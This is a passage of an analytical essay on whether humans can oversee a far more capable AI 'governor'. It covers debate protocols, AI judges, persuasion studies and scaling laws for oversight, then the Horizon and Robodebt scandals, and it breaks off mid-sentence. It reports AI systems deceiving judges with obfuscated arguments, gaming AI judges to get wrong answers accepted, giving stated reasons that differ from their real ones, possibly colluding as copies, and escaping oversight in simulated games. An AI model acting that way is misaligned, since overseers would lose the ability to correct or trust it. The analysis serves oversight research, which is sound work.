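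Suppose this produces 1,000 small questions, one of which the system has answered wrongly. If the minister checks 50 at random, she has only a 5% chance of finding the mistake. Combining the method with debate is much more efficient. If each question splits into ten, an opposing system can identify which of the ten main questions contains the mistake, then which of that question's ten parts, then which of the ten smaller questions within that part. After these three steps, the minister has only one question to settle.

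But the opponent has to know where the mistake is. A long argument can reach a false conclusion even though every step looks plausible, and the opponent may be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Elasky and colleagues mention a newer form of debate designed to reduce the problem, but don't test it. Carro and colleagues don't test it either. Their questions were difficult because people lacked specialist knowledge, not because the reasoning was long.

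Letting one small question decide the whole dispute is also risky. Suppose the minister always overestimates how well fences stop people. A dishonest system could steer every dispute towards a question about fences and win. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work that makes this point about judges' systematic errors and suggests using a varied jury. A judge who is right 90% of the time may therefore do much worse against an opponent that knows which questions the judge gets wrong.

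If the governor writes the list of questions, it may leave out one it would get wrong, such as whether neighbouring countries will retaliate. Some questions also don't get easier when split into smaller ones. The minister can count how many families the closure would separate, but she still has to decide how much that matters.

### Whether the judge rewards truth or persuasion

Each of these methods depends on a judge whom a skilful system might persuade of something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in about 19,000 text conversations. On British policy issues, the AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.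 The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.

Persuasiveness apparently depended on how many factual claims a persuader made, whether or not they were true. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If the minister needed five minutes to check each claim, one conversation would take her about three hours.

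Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That later decline would be little help with an order that takes effect within hours.

However, each person in these conversations heard from only one persuader. In a debate, an equally able opponent could have pointed out the false claims. Rahman and colleagues' results support this objection. When a lone adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of them changed their minds. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of all sessions with a lone adviser ended with a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

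But an opponent helps only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. If both systems argue equally well for either side, the judge learns nothing. There is also little evidence that refutations help judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge did about as well when two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments as when they could rebut each other. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

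Judges may therefore gain mostly from hearing a second source, rather than from seeing questioning expose a lie. A second source is still useful, but the minister shouldn't assume that the closure is justified because its defender won the argument. An opponent can also defeat a correct answer, as Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critic shows.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge who checks an AI governor's written reasons may wrongly assume that those reasons led to the ruling. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that current AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that it isn't clear whether those arguments motivate their decisions.

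A valid mathematical proof is valid however the model came up with it. But how the system reached its decision matters for the border order, because nobody can check the order completely and the minister will use the stated reasons to predict what the system will do next. Suppose the system chose closure because its training data often mention new viruses and closed borders together, and only then wrote an argument based on transmission rates. The argument might be sound, but it would be a poor guide to how the system will respond to a virus that closed borders can't stop.

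The war-crimes experiment suggested that human judges have the same problem. Consistency tests can help expose it in an AI system. If the system calls a fact irrelevant but its ruling changes with that fact, its stated reasons are incomplete. GPT-4o passed such a test on the defendant's character, but the test covered only one fact in one case. Testers also have to guess what a hidden reason might be before they can find it this way.

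Training could make a governor's stated reasons less reliable. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the model reasons privately before it writes its solution, and the judge sees only the solution. Training a governor this way would reward it for giving reasons that the judge accepts, whether or not it acted on them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that a government could solve this problem for some systems, but not others, by making the developer disclose how they work. The risk-scoring software COMPAS is opaque mainly because its formula is a trade secret, and anyone with statistical training could assess the formula if the company published it. For the most advanced models, Rost thinks that even full access to the model and its training records would not be enough. He bases this on a comparison of six existing arrangements for governing AI, which he rated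 alone. He acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may be weak simply because of how people designed them.

### AI systems that check one another

Ministers are slow and can't read everything. Other AI systems could do the judging instead, and some evidence supports this. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) finds that larger models are generally more accurate judges. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

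But debate does not reliably make AI judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could have been due to chance. The models probably scored high even before debate because their training data contained many of the answers. It would not contain the answers to questions about a new virus.

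AI judges do worse on material that looks more like a policy brief. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether they could detect faults in the work of AI research assistants, and the best judge reached only 47.5% accuracy on the finished reports. The judges generally had more trouble catching claims that the evidence did not support than errors in how an assistant had structured its use of software tools. Giving a judge the official rules may not help. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a strong judge given the written policy rejected more work but did not get better at telling good work from bad.

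High agreement rates can also hide how weak a judge is, because two judges will often agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculates that on one common benchmark, 85% agreement corresponds to a score of only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. By the formula for correlated test cases, seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent judges. Carro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels and gave some of the copies a false belief about the topic. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right.

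When seven-judge panels used a mixture of models, deliberation raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different instructions about who they were, so it isn't clear how much the mixture of models contributed. Still, a government that used AI checkers would do well to get them from different developers, because two copies of the same model might share the error that led to the border order, or might even cooperate when they are supposed to oppose each other.

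### As the gap in ability grows

A judge can miss an obvious mistake in a fluent answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics by rewarding answers that an AI judge accepted. One model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times as large, accepted the answer. With another pair of models, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

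Wang's larger judge did not prevent this, even though it was more capable than the system it reviewed. More accurate judges were fooled less, but Wang could not determine whether a judge's own skill or the gap between judge and system mattered more. Kenton and colleagues found that the model exploited a weaker judge sooner, though an extra round of debate could compensate.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight depends on the gap. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one player tries to get past another's supervision, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a score of E_G and the system it oversees has a score of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

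p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. When it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven. The scores measure skill at a particular game, and that skill can rise faster or slower than general ability. The same gap in general ability can therefore be much more dangerous in one game than in another.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% in finding sabotage in code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. They estimated lower rates for stronger systems.

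These are estimates from simplified games, and the debates used questions with known answers, so the results don't give the probability of catching a bad border order. In most of the debate tests, better judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If this held for real rulings, improving the judges would be worthwhile even as governors improved. But nobody can replace a minister with a better one every few months, as developers can with an AI judge. To keep up with a far more capable governor, a minister would have to rely on a chain of AI checkers, most of which she could not check herself.

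## Why no human could credibly dispute its rulings

A minister who cannot check a border order herself may hope that somebody else will speak up if it is wrong. But if the AI governor behind the order were far more capable than any human, officials would have a good reason to ignore whoever spoke up:

1. The governor is right more often than any human critic, and people know it.
2. So when a critic disagrees with the governor, she is probably wrong.
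3. So officials act reasonably when they dismiss her objection.
4. So the governor's real errors go uncorrected, and its record looks better than it is.

Officials could lose the ability to correct the governor by doing what looks sensible in each case, even if none of them is lazy or corrupt.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the governor makes 10,000 yes-or-no rulings and gets 99% of them right. A critic studies the same cases and gets 80% right. If their errors are independent, the cases divide like this:

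| | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Governor right | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Governor wrong | 80 | 20 |

The governor and the critic disagree in 2,060 cases, and the critic is right in 80 of them, or about 4%. An official who always sided with the critic would correct 80 errors but introduce 1,980 new ones, so he does better by always siding with the governor. But he then corrects none of the governor's 100 errors, even though the critic spotted 80 of them.

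More generally, if the governor is right with probability g and the critic with probability c, then when they disagree

odds that the critic is right = [c/(1 − c)] / [g/(1 − g)]

The odds that the critic's objection is right are 4 to 99. If her errors are independent of the governor's, an objection is more likely to be right than wrong only if she is more accurate than the governor, and by assumption no human is. Her objections are even less likely to be right if she tends to err on the same hard cases as the governor. If she were right about only 30 of the governor's 100 errors, while still right 80% of the time overall, about 1.5% of her objections would be correct.

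### How well the argument holds up

People probably would not know the governor's accuracy, because a figure like 99% would be hard to establish for border closures, which are rare and have no agreed marking scheme. But if officials believed the figure, they would find it hard to discover that it was wrong. If the governor were really right only 70% of the time, it would disagree with the critic 3,800 times instead of 2,060, and she would be right in 63% of those disagreements. Officials could notice the extra disagreements without settling any of them, but they would see about the same number if the governor were right 99% of the time and the critic only 62%. Officials who already trusted the governor would probably conclude that the critic was worse than they had thought.

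Even a correct average can mislead officials about a particular kind of case. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 cases are unusual, and the governor gets only 65% of those right. They account for 70 of its 100 errors. If the critic is still right 80% of the time in these cases, 68% of her objections to the governor's rulings in them are correct, but officials who go by its overall accuracy of 99% will dismiss her objections. The critic is probably wrong only if the governor is better than she is at cases like the one in dispute, and officials may not know which cases are alike.

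An objection can be worth reviewing even if it is probably wrong. Of the rulings the critic objects to, 4% are errors, compared with 1% of all rulings and 0.25% of those she accepts. An inspector who could recognise an error by looking closely would find one in every 26 disputed rulings, instead of one in every 100 picked at random. If a family loses its home because of an error and a review takes a few hours, 26 reviews are well worth doing. Such inspectors usually exist for today's limited systems, but there may be none for a far more capable governor. Officials could then only decide whether to believe the objection.

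They could still count how many people object. If four critics, each right 80% of the time and independent of one another, all reject the same ruling, the odds that they are right are 4⁴/99, or about 2.6 to 1. They would unanimously reject about 57 of the 10,000 rulings, and 41 of those would be errors. So a group can credibly dispute a ruling even if none of its members could do so alone. If the governor were right 99.99% of the time, seven such critics would have to agree before a ruling was more likely wrong than right, and they would unanimously reject only about a fifth of its errors. But seven human experts are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, since they learned from the same textbooks and from each other.

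The governor's record can look better than it is when its errors are hard to see. If a dam bursts after the governor has declared it safe, anyone can see the mistake. But if the governor closes a border, nobody sees what would have happened had it stayed open, and an objection may be the only sign of an error. If officials reject all 2,060 objections and count only successful challenges as errors, they will record an error rate of zero. Even a critic who was always right would lose all 100 of her objections, and officials would think her stubborn.

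### Choosing which expert to believe

An official who has to choose between the governor and its critic is in the position of a layperson facing two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how the layperson can justifiably decide which one to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for her to judge the issue herself, because training gives experts a large advantage over her. Goldman instead discusses five sources of evidence for judging the experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

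A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's claims are true, but she can see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable, though not conclusive, sign of greater expertise. It is of little use with a far more capable AI governor, because nobody disputes that the governor knows more than its critic, and it would probably win the exchange whether or not its ruling was right.

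The agreement of other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and then expert Y says that he believes it too. Goldman shows that Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower who believes whatever X believes, he is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A human follower's agreement may count for something if followers tend to choose their gurus well, but a copy of an AI governor did not choose to agree with the original. Running a second copy can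 reveal that a ruling was a fluke, but it will not reveal an error that every copy makes.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award them check that a candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental. No human could check whether an AI governor had mastered methods beyond human understanding. People could only certify how it did on tests, which have their own weaknesses.

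Experts' interests are easier for a layperson to investigate. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can find this worrying without understanding oncology. Similarly, citizens can find out who built an AI governor, who tested it and who profits from its rulings. But they can't look up what the system itself is aiming at, and if it has no rivals, they can't turn to a less biased expert.

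Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only an expert could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions repeatedly come true in this way, laypeople can tell she is an expert without becoming experts themselves. This would work for a governor's forecasts of inflation or tax revenue. It works much less well for a claim that closing the borders saved 18,000 lives, because nobody can later see for themselves whether it is true.

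When there is one expert and no peers, people can still use some information about interests and, for claims that time will settle, track records. This may be enough to justify trusting the governor in general, but it gives an official very little help in deciding whether a particular critic of a ruling is right.

### Whether being right gives a right to rule

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether people must obey an expert, and stop arguing, if the expert is right more often than anyone else. They mostly had human experts in mind, but the same question would arise if officials could show that the governor is right most often.

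Joseph Raz's theory is probably the most favourable to the governor. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A traveller already has reason not to bring a dangerous virus home. If the governor is much better than she is at judging which journeys are dangerous, she will act on that reason better by obeying the governor, even if she doesn't understand its forecasts. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry.

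According to Rost, Raz also restricts the theory to situations in which people can still evaluate the authority's performance for themselves. If so, the theory doesn't remove the need for checking, because people can't tell whether the governor has authority unless they can tell whether obeying it serves them. Rondel (2012) objects in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound results cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions. Taking part in a vote may give people reason to accept a result they consider mistaken, but they would have no such reason to accept a mistaken ruling by the governor.

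In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher sets out a version of David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The argument is roughly that some outcomes are better than others, and that we should judge ways of making decisions by whether they reach the better ones. Some people know more than others about how to do that, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. An AI governor would make the premise about superior knowledge much harder to deny.

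Estlund does not accept the conclusion. He objects that expertise doesn't make anyone the boss, and he requires that a way of making decisions be justifiable to the people it binds, by reasons they can understand. The demand for reasons is stronger when somebody is going to enforce the decision, as with a border closure that a traveller cannot refuse. One could object that patients often accept treatments they don't understand, but they are free to refuse an operation.

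Robert Dahl argued against what he called guardianship, meaning rule by a class of people with superior knowledge. In Rost's summary, Dahl held that it was practically impossible for anyone to have the knowledge and virtue this required, and that no group had ever shown it had them. A far more capable AI governor might have the knowledge, which would weaken that part of Dahl's argument. But his objection about virtue would still apply, because the governor's "virtue" would be its alignment, which people would find hard to verify.

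Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to a governor with both. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and you are dominated if somebody has the uncontrolled power to interfere in your life arbitrarily, whether or not he uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still dominated. On this view, a long record of excellent rulings does not make people free unless they can effectively contest and control the governor. A legal right to object would not be enough, because in the example with 10,000 rulings, the critic could use that right 2,060 times and officials would have reasonable grounds for rejecting her every time.

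Danaher applies similar concerns to systems that already exist. He thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free space. The workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that people could come to depend on algorithms for public decisions in the same way, as they adopt one convenient system after another. He argues that when a system has power over people, they should be able to examine the factors behind its decisions as well as know its general purpose.

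He doesn't conclude that governments should refuse to use such systems. The systems may catch more tax evaders than understaffed agencies can, and they may be less biased than officials. If so, a society that used them would give up some understanding and participation for better and perhaps fairer results. The governor's greater accuracy doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other, because that is a question of values.

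### Whether rulers and ruled must have similar abilities

Rost claims that these theories share an assumption nobody had needed to state, that the minds of rulers and ruled are roughly on a par. He calls this cognitive comparability. Pettit's kind of control requires people to recognise arbitrary interference, and Raz's kind of authority requires them to be able to assess a record. John Rawls held that political power must be justifiable by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens must be able to follow those reasons. In Rost's view, these requirements, like the ordinary checks on officials, would all fail if the ruler's thinking were beyond human comprehension.

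He distinguishes this from ordinary obscurity. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. If a governor relied on mental operations that humans cannot perform, no amount of diligence or disclosure would let them follow its reasoning.

The claim conflates having a similar kind of mind with being able to check somebody's decisions. A human mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would be of the same kind, but it could write more in an afternoon than its critics could read in their lives. A system with a completely alien way of thinking might produce short proofs that anyone could verify. The theories require that people can check enough to mount a real challenge. Similar minds make this easier, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

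Raz's theory and Dahl's point about knowledge depend on this, but Estlund's claim that expertise does not make anyone the boss holds however large the gap in ability becomes. Rost thinks Pettit's idea of control needs new theoretical work before it can apply to a governor that nobody can effectively contest. But Pettit's theory already seems to give a clear answer, that such a governor dominates people and should not have the power. Someone who wants the governor's benefits may not like that answer, but that doesn't mean the theory fails.

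Existing systems suggest that secrecy, as well as a gap in ability, can prevent people from disputing decisions. In his comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, Rost judges American sentencing software to be "strained" on both legitimacy and freedom from domination, even though the main obstacle to assessing COMPAS is that its formula is secret. He rates the accountability of American regulation of AI medical devices as "strong" because reviewers can assess most of the devices, and the regulator publishes its decisions and can order recalls.

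Courts and central banks seem to be a more direct counterexample to Rost's claim. Most people cannot assess their rulings on patents, medical negligence and interest rates, yet few think this makes their authority illegitimate. But other experts can assess these rulings. A central bank's critics include economists who used to work there, and dissenting judges publish their reasons alongside the majority's. Most citizens rely on disputes between people of similar ability, so it matters that these institutions have peers. Danaher adds that our current deference to experts is a compromise and not something to cherish. We should probably defer less if we can.

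### When another AI system takes the objector's side

Rival AI systems could be the missing peers. Rost's analysis assumes a single governor, and he concedes that some of his conclusions might change if several systems with different aims checked one another.

If the governor and a second system are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they would disagree on only 198 of 10,000 rulings, and each would be right in half of those cases. The second system would object to 99 of the governor's 100 errors. An official could no longer dismiss an objection by saying that the critic is less able than the governor.

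He would still have to decide who was right. Suppose he asks the human critic, who is right 80% of the time, to settle each of the 198 disputes. The number of wrong rulings then falls from 100 to about 41. Her judgment was nearly useless against the governor's alone, but it becomes valuable when two stronger systems disagree. (She would probably do worse than 80% on cases that divide them, and experiments on AI debate give mixed results about how well people judge such disputes.)

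This depends on the systems making different mistakes. If each made 100 errors and they shared 90 of them, they would disagree only 20 times, and the critic's help would reduce wrong rulings only from 100 to 94. A government would also have to make sure that objectors could use a rival system as capable as its own.

Danaher is doubtful about giving citizens their own AI assistants. Companies and governments control the large datasets that make such systems powerful, and most people would have to rely on somebody else to design their assistant. He also points out that the humans in the best human-computer chess teams of the time were not the strongest players, who were too inclined to overrule the computer. A citizen whose assistant argued against the government's system might likewise have a better chance of winning if she did not interfere. This might protect her interests, but she would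 not understand the decision any better.

### What people can dispute without being cleverer

The calculation with 2,060 disagreements assumes that the critic and the governor answer the same question using the same information, but often they don't. Suppose a border order keeps out a woman because records show that she was in an infected city last week, when she was actually at home. She doesn't need to understand epidemics to dispute this. If people are right 99.9% of the time about where they were, and the governor is right 99% of the time, the odds that she is right and the governor is wrong are 999 to 99, or about ten to one. Some people will lie, so officials should ask for evidence, but they have no reason to assume that the governor knows better.

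People can also dispute the procedure, for example by showing that the governor ignored a document or missed a deadline. The law already gives them some help. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe two European rights to an explanation. The right in EU data protection law applies only to fully automated decisions, while the one in the AI Act also covers systems that assist judges. The EU's Court of Justice has said that the data protection right exists mainly to let people contest decisions.

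A useful explanation has to be specific. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian court cases, comes only with a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system that helps select cases for review, gives reasons for each result, and a person can check whether those reasons fit her case. But Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that such reasons may sound plausible but only approximate what a system did. If a governor's stated reasons are not its real ones, refuting them may not change its ruling.

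People can also dispute a ruling because it is inconsistent with another. If the governor lets one lorry driver through and turns back another with the same cargo and route, the second driver can ask why. A far more capable governor may have noticed a real difference, and could presumably also invent one that people would accept. The driver may not be able to tell whether the difference is real, but he has shown that the ruling needs a justification.

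A conflict of interest can be grounds for complaint even if nobody can show the ruling is wrong. Suppose the governor closes a border, and its developer sells border-control equipment. A citizen can demand that somebody else review the closure, just as a litigant can object to a judge who owns shares in the other party. The litigant doesn't first have to prove that the shares affected the judgment.

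People can also dispute the values behind a ruling. Knowing exactly how many families a closure will separate wouldn't make the governor an authority on how much that matters. Objections of this kind have had an effect in the EU, where national parliaments can object to a proposed law on the ground that it concerns something member states should handle themselves. In 2012 twelve parliaments did so over a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes. As Rost recounts, legal scholars noted that the parliaments were mostly disputing the proposal's political merits. The European Commission rejected their legal argument but withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked political support among governments. The parliaments got what they wanted without showing that they understood the proposal better than the Commission did.

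In a very close case, where either ruling is defensible, the governor's superior accuracy may be irrelevant. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A human's coin flip is no more accurate than a machine's, and human judges may be less consistent. But people can question a human judge, criticise her and campaign for a different kind of judge next time. Posner also points out that human judges belong to institutions that respond, directly or indirectly, to political and social pressure.

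Deciding which cases are close is difficult. If the governor decides, it can keep a case for itself by declaring the answer clear. If humans decide, they may treat a case as close merely because they don't understand it.

Being heard may matter even to people who lose. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish theories on which contesting a decision is valuable because it corrects errors from those on which it is valuable because it respects people's dignity, either as rational agents or as members of a community. A process can have one kind of value without the other. For example, an official could listen politely to all 2,060 of the critic's objections and reject every one, which would let her have her say but leave the governor's 100 errors uncorrected.

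Together, these grounds would let people challenge many bad rulings, even by a far more capable governor. But they wouldn't let anyone show that a lawful, consistent and well-intentioned border closure will fail to stop the virus. Good grounds also don't help if officials won't consider them, as happened to people who disputed computer-generated debts in Britain's Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme.

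## What happened when a computer's output was presumed right

In Britain's Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials treated a computer's output as right unless the people accused on the basis of it could prove otherwise. Neither case involved modern AI, since Horizon was accounting software and Robodebt relied on simple division. The cases show how presuming a computer right affects people who dispute its output, but not how an AI governor would behave.

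### Why sub-postmasters could not prove Horizon wrong

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses. Around 2000 the state-owned Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu operated. Every four or five weeks, the cash and stock in a branch had to match Horizon's figures. If Horizon calculated that the safe should hold £25,000 and the sub-postmaster counted only £20,000, the Post Office could demand the £5,000 difference, end her contract and prosecute her for theft or false accounting.

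Before 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule, and Parliament did so. The Post Office had lobbied for the change, according to Law Gazette. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not, as they already did for simpler devices such as traffic lights.

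The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that to overcome this presumption, a defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly. The prosecution then has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster saw only her own branch, and other people held the evidence of faults. According to Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, a High Court ruling, Horizon did not alert sub-postmasters to its own bugs. Only the audit data, which Fujitsu held, recorded which keys somebody had pressed in a branch. Even the Post Office had to request these data from Fujitsu, which charged it hundreds of pounds for each request beyond a yearly allowance.

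In a dispute over £76.09, the audit data contradicted the Post Office's ordinary records. A customer paid a telephone bill at a branch in Lepton in October 2012, and according to the ordinary records, the sub-postmaster then reversed the payment. The Post Office charged him for it. He paid, but he denied the reversal and hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer finally consulted the audit data and confirmed that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and Fraser notes that the error would not have come to light if he had paid without contesting the charge.

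Sub-postmasters achieved little by testimony alone. One named Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, said he moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and saw it vanish from the accounts. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Fraser called such denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

Courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which draws on the public inquiry's first report. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 people went to prison and only 50 to 60 defendants were not convicted. The inquiry's chair thinks there is a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

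The Post Office then treated its own findings against sub-postmasters as evidence that Horizon worked. In July 2016 its solicitors wrote that its investigations had "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct in branches". But its investigators rarely consulted the audit data, so they would have reached this conclusion whether or not Horizon was at fault.

### Why a low error rate does not settle a dispute

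In court, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money because of a Horizon bug. Fraser rejected this. Even if errors had been rare, that would not have shown who was at fault when a shortfall appeared.

Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts monthly, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 balances. The system is right 99.95% of the time, but it produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If 60 sub-postmasters a year steal money and deny it, and we ignore honest mistakes, half of the disputed shortfalls are the computer's fault. A court that knew only the 99.95% figure might convict all 120 people.

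So a presumption that makes sense for a computer's output in general can be badly wrong for the small share that people dispute. The agreed question in the High Court was about that disputed share. Fraser had to decide whether Horizon was extremely unlikely to be the cause once a branch had an unexplained shortfall. He found that this was untrue for the whole period from 2000 to 2017.

### The evidence that broke the presumption

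*Computer Weekly* reported the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but a court found Horizon unreliable only ten years later, in a group action by 555 claimants. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It agreed to pay the claimants £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

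The group action gave the claimants a technical expert and access to Fujitsu's internal records, both of which lone defendants had lacked. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, worked from the top down and estimated that bugs could explain at most 0.4% of the losses that the claimants blamed on Horizon. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, read Fujitsu's incident reports and its logs of known errors. In a February 2006 report, a Fujitsu engineer had written that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

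By the end of the trial, even Worden accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence and found more bugs. He concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the reliability of the version that replaced it in 2010 was questionable. The version in use from 2017 was far better.

Some of Fraser's evidence was weaker than the rest. Until 2012, staff had to copy lottery sales into Horizon from a separate terminal. The Post Office then automated the transfer, and the value of lottery-related corrections to branch accounts fell below £1 million that year, from £22.8 million in 2007. Fraser took this as a sign that the system's design, rather than careless staff, had been at fault. But corrections had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011, so the automation cannot explain most of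 the decline. The incident reports are better evidence because they record particular faults that Fujitsu's own staff recognised at the time.

Managers also had chances to find out sooner. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point response to one campaigner's criticisms of Horizon, but later that day a senior colleague told staff to "stand down". According to a later internal paper, the board heard that same month that the organisation's IT was "not fit for purpose".

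### The law and the inquiry since 2019

In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), the statute has quashed 611 convictions so far. Victims had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Another 174 people had not answered official letters about whether their convictions should be quashed, and a lawyer for claimants suggested many were too traumatised or mistrustful to reply.

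The public inquiry has not finished either. Its chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) says participants later heard that the rest was highly unlikely before September 2026. Police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that a staff shortage could delay this by up to five years.

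The legal presumption still appears to be in force. In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, while warning that reform could affect the many prosecutions that rely on computers, such as those for driving offences. It proposed that any change should cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, and exclude breathalyser readings and text messages. Probable Futures, an academic project, wants to put the burden of proof on the prosecution and have courts examine complex probabilistic systems more closely than simple regulated devices.

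This distinction is sensible, because the presumption fits AI poorly. The presumption is that a computer was "operating correctly", which has a fairly definite meaning for accounting software because its sums are either right or wrong. An AI model can run exactly as its developers built it and still misjudge an epidemic, so a defendant who had to prove a malfunction might fail even if the ruling were wrong. Robodebt shows that much simpler software can also run as built and produce wrong results.

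### How Robodebt created debts by averaging

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. The main fault lay in the method its software was supposed to apply.

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office passed on employers' income figures for a whole year or a long part of it. Where the benefits department had no better information, Robodebt assumed that the person had earned the total in equal amounts each fortnight.

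Suppose, to simplify the real rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit, A$6,500 in total. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 in the rest of the year. She owes nothing. But her average income over the 26 fortnights is A$1,000, which would reduce the benefit to

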